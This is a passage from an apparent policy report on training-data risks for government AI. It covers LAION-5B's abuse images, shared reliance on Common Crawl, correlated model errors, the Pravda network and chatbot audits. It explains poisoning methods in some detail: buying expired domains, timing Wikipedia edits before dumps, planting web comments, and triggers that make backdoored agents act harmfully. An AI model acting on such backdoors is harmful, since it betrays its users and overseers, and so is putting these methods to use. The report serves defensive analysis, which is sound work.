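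In the same announcement, LAION "strongly" urged laboratories to switch if they were still using the old version, as it evidently expected some were eight months after the withdrawal.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models that developers had already trained. The surest way to remove an image's influence from a model is to train the model again without it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models, that there were "probably thousands" based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and that he knew of no platform that had removed any. His report recommended withdrawing those that lacked safety measures.

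It was unclear who should withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5. LAION had supplied the data with funding from Stability AI, but Stability told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released the model. Runway eventually took it off Hugging Face around the time LAION released the cleaned dataset, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then, other users had copies. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one of them, a mirror of the "now deprecated" original, and gives instructions for running it.

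An agency would face the same difficulty with the vehicle detector. If the makers of its pretrained model announced a fault in their data, the detector would keep running unchanged on its closed network. During the Anthropic dispute, a fixed copy protected the Defense Department because the supplier could not alter it. For the same reason, a recall has no effect on a fixed copy unless the agency knows what went into it, for example from a bill of materials that lists its datasets.

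### How many models draw on Common Crawl

LAION-5B was itself filtered from a larger shared source, Common Crawl. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, checked the research papers of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 for use of Common Crawl. At least 30 of the models, or 64 percent, had used it. The true share may be higher, because the makers of some popular models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, did not disclose their data. More than 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. The organisation that runs Common Crawl had three employees when Baack studied it.

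Developers train on filtered versions of the archive because the raw text contains too much spam, pornography and repetition. Most reuse a version that somebody else has filtered, such as Google's C4 or EleutherAI's Pile-CC. A corrupted page in the archive reaches a model only if it gets through the filter used for that model, but a corrupted copy of C4 would reach everyone who downloaded it. Using a different year's crawl gives limited protection, since about half of the web addresses in each crawl also appeared in earlier ones.

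Developers also use Common Crawl out of habit, which reinforces the concentration. BigScience, an international project that built an open alternative to the leading companies' models, added Common Crawl data partly because leaving it out might have made its model hard to compare with others. Some large companies are less dependent on Common Crawl. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Data from these crawlers is not affected by mistakes Common Crawl makes in collecting or storing pages, but it can still include the same bad page from the same website.

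More recent sources give no comparable percentage. *Common Corpus* (2025) states that "nearly all language models to date" share the approach GPT-3 introduced, combining filtered web data with other digitised sources. That paper presents an alternative dataset, so its authors have some interest in stressing how similar the others are. According to research by the journalist Alex Reisner, cited by PPC Land, Common Crawl's archives have appeared in the training data of thousands of models. I would guess many of those are adaptations of a much smaller number of pretrained models. Baack's 64 percent is older but still the most useful figure, because we know what he counted.

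### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An agency might try to protect itself by buying models from several suppliers, but this works only if the models fail on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They compared the models in pairs and looked only at questions both had got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

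| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected if they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But accurate models also tended to share errors even when they had different makers and designs, so an agency that buys the best model from each of several companies may get less variety than it expects. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. It is natural to suspect a shared lineage, but a buyer with both models could not have learned of it from the suppliers' public statements.

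The study did not measure how much training data the models shared, so it does not show that common data causes common errors. Models might also make the same error because some questions have a tempting wrong answer that would mislead almost anyone. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the shared errors too, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. This might help explain why the better models seem so alike.

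*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the comparison answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent, depending on the question. The models' wrong answers were clearly correlated because of something the models had in common, but they did not behave as copies of a single model.

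Shared errors also weaken two common safeguards. The first is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. Weaker models presumably lowered the vote's accuracy too, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

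Another safeguard is to have one model grade another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. The effect was often stronger when the judge and the model it graded came from the same company.

They also simulated a job market, which is closer to the situation of many agencies screening the same material. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since competent recruiters would also agree about weak candidates, but it does show that 20 systems bought separately can provide far fewer than 20 independent judgments.

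### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose that 20 agencies each run an AI system with a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the systems share no parts, the chance that none has a flaw is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 percent, so the chance that at least one has a flaw is about 18 percent. The chance that all 20 have one is 0.01<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>.

If all 20 agencies instead rely on the same part, and that part has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, there is a 99 percent chance that no agency is affected and a 1 percent chance that all of them are. The expected number of affected agencies, meaning the average over many repetitions, is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 in both cases. Sharing the part doesn't change this average, but it replaces frequent small failures with rare ones that affect every agency.

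Whether that is a bad trade depends on how the damage adds up. Separate parts are better if agencies can cover for one another, because an isolated failure is then tolerable, while a simultaneous one may be disastrous. But if all 20 agencies hold the same secret and one compromised system is enough to leak it, the shared part is safer, because the chance of a leak is 1 percent instead of 18 percent.

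Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If half the agencies used one model and half used a second, independent model, the chance that all 20 failed together would drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, though the chance that at least ten failed would rise to about 2 percent. A hidden common source, such as a shared dataset, would undo much of the benefit. Even if only a tenth of each agency's 1 percent risk came from such a source, all 20 would fail together about once in 1,000 cases, compared with 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> if their systems were fully independent.

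Nobody has published a measurement of this concentration in classified systems. Outsiders do not know how many agencies share a given dataset or model, or how likely it is to be flawed, so the figures of 20 and 1 percent are only illustrations. Baack's count covers publicly documented language models and is not direct evidence about military ones.

### Whether scrutiny makes up for concentration

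Defenders of shared datasets and models reply that more people check them. LAION argues that an open dataset is safer because anyone can inspect it, and Thiel told Hendrix that he could do his analysis only because LAION had been open about its data. He suspected that other image generators were trained on datasets with the same problem, which outsiders could not examine. If such scrutiny makes shared datasets and models less likely to be flawed than private ones, it could offset the risk of many systems failing at once.

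To be as safe as separate parts, a shared part must be less likely to be flawed, and how much less depends on how many agencies must fail at once to cause a national emergency. When agencies share a part, the chance of any number of them failing together is the chance that the part is flawed. The table gives the risk at which a shared part would be as safe as 20 separate parts with a 1 percent risk each.

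| Failures that cause an emergency | Chance with separate parts | Reduction needed in the shared part's 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18% | None |
| 2 or more | 1.7% | None |
| 3 or more | 0.10% | About 10 times |
| 4 or more | 0.0043% | About 235 times |
| 5 or more | 0.00014% | About 7,300 times |
| All 20 | 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> | Out of reach |

A tenfold reduction seems possible for a fault that people know how to look for, but a reduction of several thousand times does not, at least judging by LAION-5B. Thiel said that the dataset's makers could have filtered out every known abuse image while building it if they had consulted a child-safety organisation. The tools existed, and people in the field had exchanged stories about bad material for some time, but nobody measured the problem until late 2023, partly because the law discouraged them from looking. Google's developers had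 already audited LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, but others still used LAION's data.

Abuse images were also comparatively easy to find, because child-protection organisations had millions of hashes to compare them with. No such list exists for a new backdoor. Popularity brings in more reviewers, but it also makes an attack more likely, because a saboteur who can corrupt only one component will prefer a widely used one.

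## Two experiments on how little poisoned data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), contained the warning that led LAION to store a hash of every image. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training dataset and studied the damage. Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, asked whether an outsider could actually get corrupted examples into a real dataset. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute examined how many corrupted examples an attacker would need.

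### Links that change after a dataset's makers have listed them

A developer who downloads pictures from a list of links such as LAION-5B, sometimes years after it was compiled, trusts that each link still leads to the same picture. Often it does not, because websites only rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put different pictures at the old addresses, and the dataset will still pair them with the original captions.

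Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets that worked this way. Three contained celebrities' faces and seven contained captioned pictures, including four collections from LAION. All ten listed images on expired domains. The share of such images ranged from 0.29 percent in LAION's largest English collection to 6.48 percent in PubFig, a set of faces from 2010. COYO-700M, a newer set of captioned pictures, already listed images on expired domains the day it was released, because some domains had lapsed during the year its makers spent collecting it.

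For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 41,000 of LAION-400M's 408 million images, or 75,000 of COYO-700M's 747 million.

To test whether so few images could matter, the team replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on it. In 60 percent of attempts, the replacements made the model misclassify a picture that the researchers had chosen in advance. In another test, the replacements made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 percent of the time.

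So $60 would buy about 40 times as many images as this attack needed, but the attacker cannot edit the captions and has to find domains whose pictures already have suitable ones. The experiment allowed $1,000 for that, which is still a trivial sum for an intelligence service. A more important limit is that the poison changed the model's answer for one known picture. An attacker who wanted the vehicle detector to overlook a certain type of truck would have to change its answers for satellite photographs that had not yet been taken. Success also depends heavily on the target, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises the field for reporting averages that hide this variation.

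The attack affects only people who download the pictures after an attacker has bought a domain. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every request with an error message and kept a log. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

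### Wikipedia edits that outlast their correction

Developers also trust that volunteers have reviewed the text in a copy of Wikipedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live pages, so they train on complete copies that it publishes twice a month. The copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker can insert a falsehood shortly before the process reaches an article. The falsehood then stays in the copy even if a volunteer corrects the live page soon afterwards.

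Without making any edits, the researchers used 18 months of Wikipedia's public records to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 percent of the articles in an English copy. They expect blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison, and the most vulnerable had an estimated rate of 25.3 percent. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. An agency that uses a model to read a less common language may therefore be more exposed than one that works in English.

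Wikipedia is a small part of what current models learn from. It supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, Wikipedia's small share would make the weakness fairly minor.

### What hash checks can and cannot do for a dataset

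For datasets made of links, Carlini and colleagues proposed that the makers publish a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that a user's download program can discard any image that no longer matches. The makers of six of the ten datasets published hashes: LAION for its four collections, and Google for Conceptual Captions 3M and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program used for about three-quarters of the downloads they saw.

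Publishing hashes doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, the two face datasets that already had hashes, had no official download program, and most of the popular unofficial ones ignored the hashes. Three large datasets released after the warning (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) did not include hashes.

A strict hash check is also wasteful, because websites resize and recompress images for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would discard 1.8 million images, nearly all presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which PhotoDNA uses, would tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to fool them. A defence agency could avoid both problems by getting the original files from a trusted source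 and keeping them, much like the repository of known-good versions that Lohn recommended.

Even a perfect check would have let through every abuse image in LAION-5B, because those were in the original list.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in a random order, or delaying each copy so that it could include volunteers' corrections. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50 to 90 percent. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, which has neither a trusted original to compare with nor editors to review changes. This is a serious gap because many language models draw on Common Crawl.

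### How 250 documents affected models of four sizes

Earlier experiments on language models typically assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, large models would be safer, because 0.1 percent of a very large dataset is more text than an attacker could realistically plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by fixing the number of poisoned documents and varying the size of the model.

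The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, taught the model a simple backdoor, which was to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

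With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed at every size. With 250, it worked at every size. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all, which gives the following shares:

| Model (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Equivalent to one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
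| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

If the attack's success had depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 of them for the largest model to match the percentage used for the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the lower percentage.

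The team took several precautions against a false result. It tested each model on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and the gibberish appeared only with the trigger. It repeated every training run three times from different random starting points, producing 72 models in total. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and the results changed little. In a separate test on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, but a similar-looking phrase did not.

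This result weakens the argument that shared web data is too large for a single attacker's additions to matter. It also makes the Wikipedia result look more serious, since a few hundred altered articles are a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia. But in this experiment the researchers added the poisoned data directly to the training set. A real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would then have to survive further training.

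### Whether poisoned text gets through a developer's filters

Most studies of poisoning skip the filters, as *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out. Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tried to measure this stage. They simulated an attacker who leaves comments on other people's websites, then followed the comments through the steps that turn web pages into training data:

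1. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had a comment section.
2. When software extracted the plain text from those pages, 71.9 percent of the planted comments remained.
3. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5 percent passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 percent. The researchers conclude that to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements, the other route they examined, failed completely because the text extraction left them out.

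The figure of 250 may not apply to comments, though. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain only a small fraction of the poisoned text that Souly and colleagues used. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The backdoor in the 2025 experiment is therefore among the easiest kinds to remove by accident, while a plausible falsehood of the sort that propaganda sites publish is more likely to get through.

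Researchers disagree about how well defenders could detect poisoned data. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argue that poisoning strong enough to work must leave a statistical trace. Their test roughly matched the best existing methods on two standard image datasets. However, it is mathematically guaranteed only to do better than guessing, and it requires a source that was clean at some earlier time. An agency could meet that requirement for a dataset it had made itself, but hardly for data from the web.

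In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic. Their poison survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend that developers also examine the finished model. The two results can both be true, because detecting that somebody has tampered with a dataset is easier than identifying the bad examples. Detecting tampering may be enough for an agency, since it can refuse the dataset.

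### Whether a backdoor survives further training

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. They found that more training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set out to replicate earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, reports that a gibberish backdoor in that work persisted through post-training even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned.

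The most direct evidence so far comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers poisoned the initial training data of three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor, designed to make the agent take a harmful action when a trigger appeared, survived this later training. The largest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of the test requests containing the more effective of two triggers. The figure for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, was 13.1 percent.

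The poisoned models almost never misbehaved without the trigger and scored as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

That success required far more poisoned data than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues corrupted 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token dataset, or about 100 million tokens, which is nearly 240 times as much. When they cut the share to 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. Allowing 32 tries also makes the attack look more effective, although Hu and colleagues reasonably reply that a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times.

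Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed much more of the effect. They taught models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. One possible reason clean training removes more of a general preference than of a backdoor is that the preference can show up in ordinary answers, where training can correct it. A backdoor stays inactive during clean training because its trigger never appears, so it isn't corrected.

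None of these experiments involved a satellite-image model. Fine-tuning the vehicle detector's pretrained model on clean xView data would probably weaken some kinds of poison, but its engineers could not count on that to remove a backdoor.

Agencies would also have to protect their fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Here too, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An agency has more control at this stage because it can choose who collects and labels the data.

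### Larger models and subtler behaviour

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch on poisoned data had 13 billion parameters. By the training rule they followed, a model with 500 billion parameters would need more than 10 trillion tokens, about 40 times as much text. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough to affect a model of that size. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern continues for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

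Most of the other evidence suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. Attack success rose with model size in every set-up that Hu and colleagues tried. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two models fine-tuned with adapters, small sets of extra weights that reduce the computing power needed for fine-tuning. The model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than the one with 1.5 billion. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions a similar result from earlier work on a model with 72 billion parameters. The fading bias that Graf and colleagues observed is an exception, so the trend may hold for backdoors but not for opinions.

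The researchers chose gibberish, about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, because they could measure it without any further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complicated as leaking data. Hu and colleagues have since shown that small models can be taught a more complicated behaviour, but doing so reliably took far more poisoned data.

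An intelligence agency would probably worry most about failures that are harder to notice, such as summaries that leave out one military unit. These experiments did not test for such failures. But gibberish could also do damage. If the trigger were the name of a town, the model would become useless for reports about that town, perhaps just as fighting broke out there.

### What the attacker must know about the agency

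The attackers in these experiments needed little technical knowledge. Hu and colleagues assumed that their attacker did not know the model's design or how the developer would train it after the poisoning. An attacker who only wanted to cause trouble somewhere would not need to know which agency would buy the product.

A targeted attack is harder, because the trigger has to reach a model that outsiders ordinarily cannot query. The attacker could plant the trigger in material that the agency feeds in, such as a foreign news article or a photograph of a roof with a painted mark, or choose something ordinary that the agency's files already contain. The second approach worked much better in Hu and colleagues' tests. It produced the 92.7 percent figure, while an unusual string of characters hidden in material that the agent had to read succeeded for only 10.5 percent of requests. Knowing an agency's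 vocabulary could thus partly make up for having no access to its computers.

The behaviour must also be useful to the attacker once it starts. The harmful action in Hu and colleagues' experiment required an internet connection, so a properly closed network would have blocked it, but a vehicle detector can miss a vehicle without one. Closed networks therefore protect an agency better against theft than against incorrect model output.

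The attacker has little control over timing. Months or years may pass between a developer downloading poisoned data and an agency installing the finished model, and the developer may retrain the model on different data in the meantime. A state preparing for a possible conflict might accept such poor odds because the attempt costs so little, but it could not base a military plan on the result.

### Whether real attackers have the access that these studies assume

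Some specialists think the threat is overblown. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Edward Raff and Andrew Farris, of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and Michel Benaroch, of Syracuse University, review attacks on machine learning from the point of view of an ordinary organisation. They define the risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and judge that poisoning has a large cost but a probability close to zero. They rate it "unrealistic" if the attacker has limited knowledge of the system, and impractical even for an attacker who knows everything about it, because that attacker would have easier ways to do harm. For example, somebody who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to mislead its software could more easily alter the patient's record.

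*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) makes a related criticism. Developers guard their training data with access controls and encryption, so researchers who simply assume that an attacker can change it have not justified the assumption.

Both arguments are persuasive about data that a developer already holds. They are weaker for public data, because an attacker can buy a lapsed domain or edit an encyclopedia, and the developer then collects the poisoned data without any break-in. Raff and colleagues' main remedy has the same limitation. They recommend digitally signing every example and its label, so that the owner can detect any later change and return to an earlier version. This would be valuable for a dataset like xView, which paid annotators labelled under supervision. But they concede that it would not expose data that was bad before it was signed,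 or a dishonest annotator.

A defence agency also differs from the average organisation in both halves of their formula. Foreign intelligence services have a strong reason to attack it, and a mistake could kill people. If the potential harm is great enough, even a very small probability deserves attention. The point about easier methods still applies, though, because a service with the patience to poison web pages could also bribe a contractor or break into a supplier's network, with a much better idea of what it would gain.

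Anthropic partly agrees with the sceptics. It says that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their material into the training data, not producing enough of it, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. If so, the finding that 250 documents are enough changes the danger less than the headlines suggested, and a government can learn more about its exposure from the work of Carlini and colleagues and of Graf and colleagues, who studied how the material gets in.

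The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2023 study, the 2025 study and Hu and colleagues' paper, and Anthropic staff worked on the last two. This overlap is no reason to distrust the results, and Hu and colleagues have published their code. But Graf and colleagues, who had no such connection, found a workable way to poison the data and also found that the effect faded with fine-tuning, so replication attempts by other groups would be useful.

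An attacker who publishes a finished model avoids many of these obstacles. The attacker does not have to get past web filters or guess which pages a developer will collect, and can test the backdoor before anyone downloads the model.

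## The Pravda network and attempts to influence models through the open web

The poisoning experiments involved no real attacker. The Pravda network is the case most often cited as a real attempt. It is a large group of nearly identical websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Hardly anyone reads them, and several research groups suspect that their operators are trying to influence AI models instead.

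### What the network publishes

Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 as part of a larger operation it called Portal Kombat. It named TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as the administrator, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network copies all its material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels, translates it automatically, and posts it on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or subjects, such as NATO and the French president. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that 80 percent of the German site's sources were Telegram channels.

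The usual estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation. The group identified 97 sites, counted the articles on ten of them over 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled up. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, but 1,112 of those were on the Serbian-language site, so a different ten could have given a very different total. The estimate is probably too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days. NewsGuard now puts the network at 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*. Many of the articles are copies or translations of one another.

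The American site had only 955 visits in December 2024, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and their home pages sometimes failed to scroll. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was the automated crawlers that collect pages for search engines and training datasets. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

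This is a reasonable inference from indirect evidence. The same report suggests two other possible motives, saturating the internet and making claims more believable by repeating them in many places. It also says the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, but NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The clearest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has carried Dougan's false stories, but NewsGuard does not claim that he runs it.

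### Training data and live web search

A web page can influence a chatbot's answers through training if a crawler saves it and it gets past the developer's filters. The page can then affect answers years later, even if the chatbot runs on a closed network and the page has been taken off the web.

The other route is live web search. Many chatbots send the user's question to a search engine, read the pages it returns, and write an answer based on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model's parameters do not change, so a page affects the chatbot's answers only while the search engine keeps returning it, and the chatbot's provider can block the site at any time.

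When an answer links to a Pravda site, the chatbot almost certainly found the page through web search. A false claim repeated without a link could have come from search or from training data, and its source could be another site that published it. Audits of chatbots can therefore detect influence through search but reveal little about training. The American Sunlight Project tested no chatbots and based its warning on the design of the sites.

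The best evidence on training is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later count is a tiny share of an archive that gains about 2 billion pages with each crawl, but it is far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

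DFRLab then tried to find out whether a model had learnt such material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and let the model continue. This could not work for most Pravda articles, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. The researchers tested older propaganda instead, with mixed results:

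- The model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- The researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.
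- Common Crawl had saved many pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites, but those that DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their text with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run.

State propaganda can evidently get into a major model's training data, but its presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that it will. DFRLab writes that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", which is a stronger claim than its tests support. A model that can recite an RT article may still label it false when a user asks about it. Developers can also keep the network out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's domains.

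Filtering by domain is less effective once other websites repeat the network's claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles often cited Pravda sites. Most developers would not want to exclude Wikipedia.

### Why two audits of chatbots disagreed

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the best-known audit in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, raising each claim in three ways. In the "innocent" version, it asked neutrally whether the claim was true. In the "leading" version, it treated the claim as true and asked for details. In the "malign" version, it tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 34 percent repeated the false claim, 48 percent refuted it and 18 percent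 did neither.

The 34 percent figure does not measure the network's influence. About 151 answers repeated a claim the network had published, but only 56 answers linked to a false Pravda story, and some answers cited the network while refuting its claims. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without linking to the network. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources, so they could have used the network without linking to it. But the network copies everything it publishes, so a chatbot could also have found the same claims where they first appeared.

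*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in a Harvard journal, found a much lower rate. The researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about famous claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link as support.

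None of the 34 links appeared in answers about the famous claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore conclude that the links mostly reflect data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, rather than successful manipulation. If a user asks about an obscure rumour that only Pravda has covered, a search engine has no better source to return.

The two audits agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Pravda links appeared in 12 percent of the answers NewsGuard collected and 8 percent of those Alyukov and colleagues collected, so the chatbots seem to have encountered the network about equally often. Most of the difference between 34 and 5 percent probably comes from the wording of the questions and the scoring. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or tried to extract misinformation, while the 13 questions in the later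 study were neutral and asked for sources. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim.

The choice of chatbots also affected the results. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links in the later study and cited Pravda in 27 percent of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. The chatbots may also have done better because Alyukov and colleagues tested them in April 2025, after NewsGuard had published corrections of the five claims the study borrowed, so at least some reliable coverage of those claims existed. When an academic informally tried two of the same claims that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called them false and linked to fact-checkers (University of Technology Sydney, 2025).

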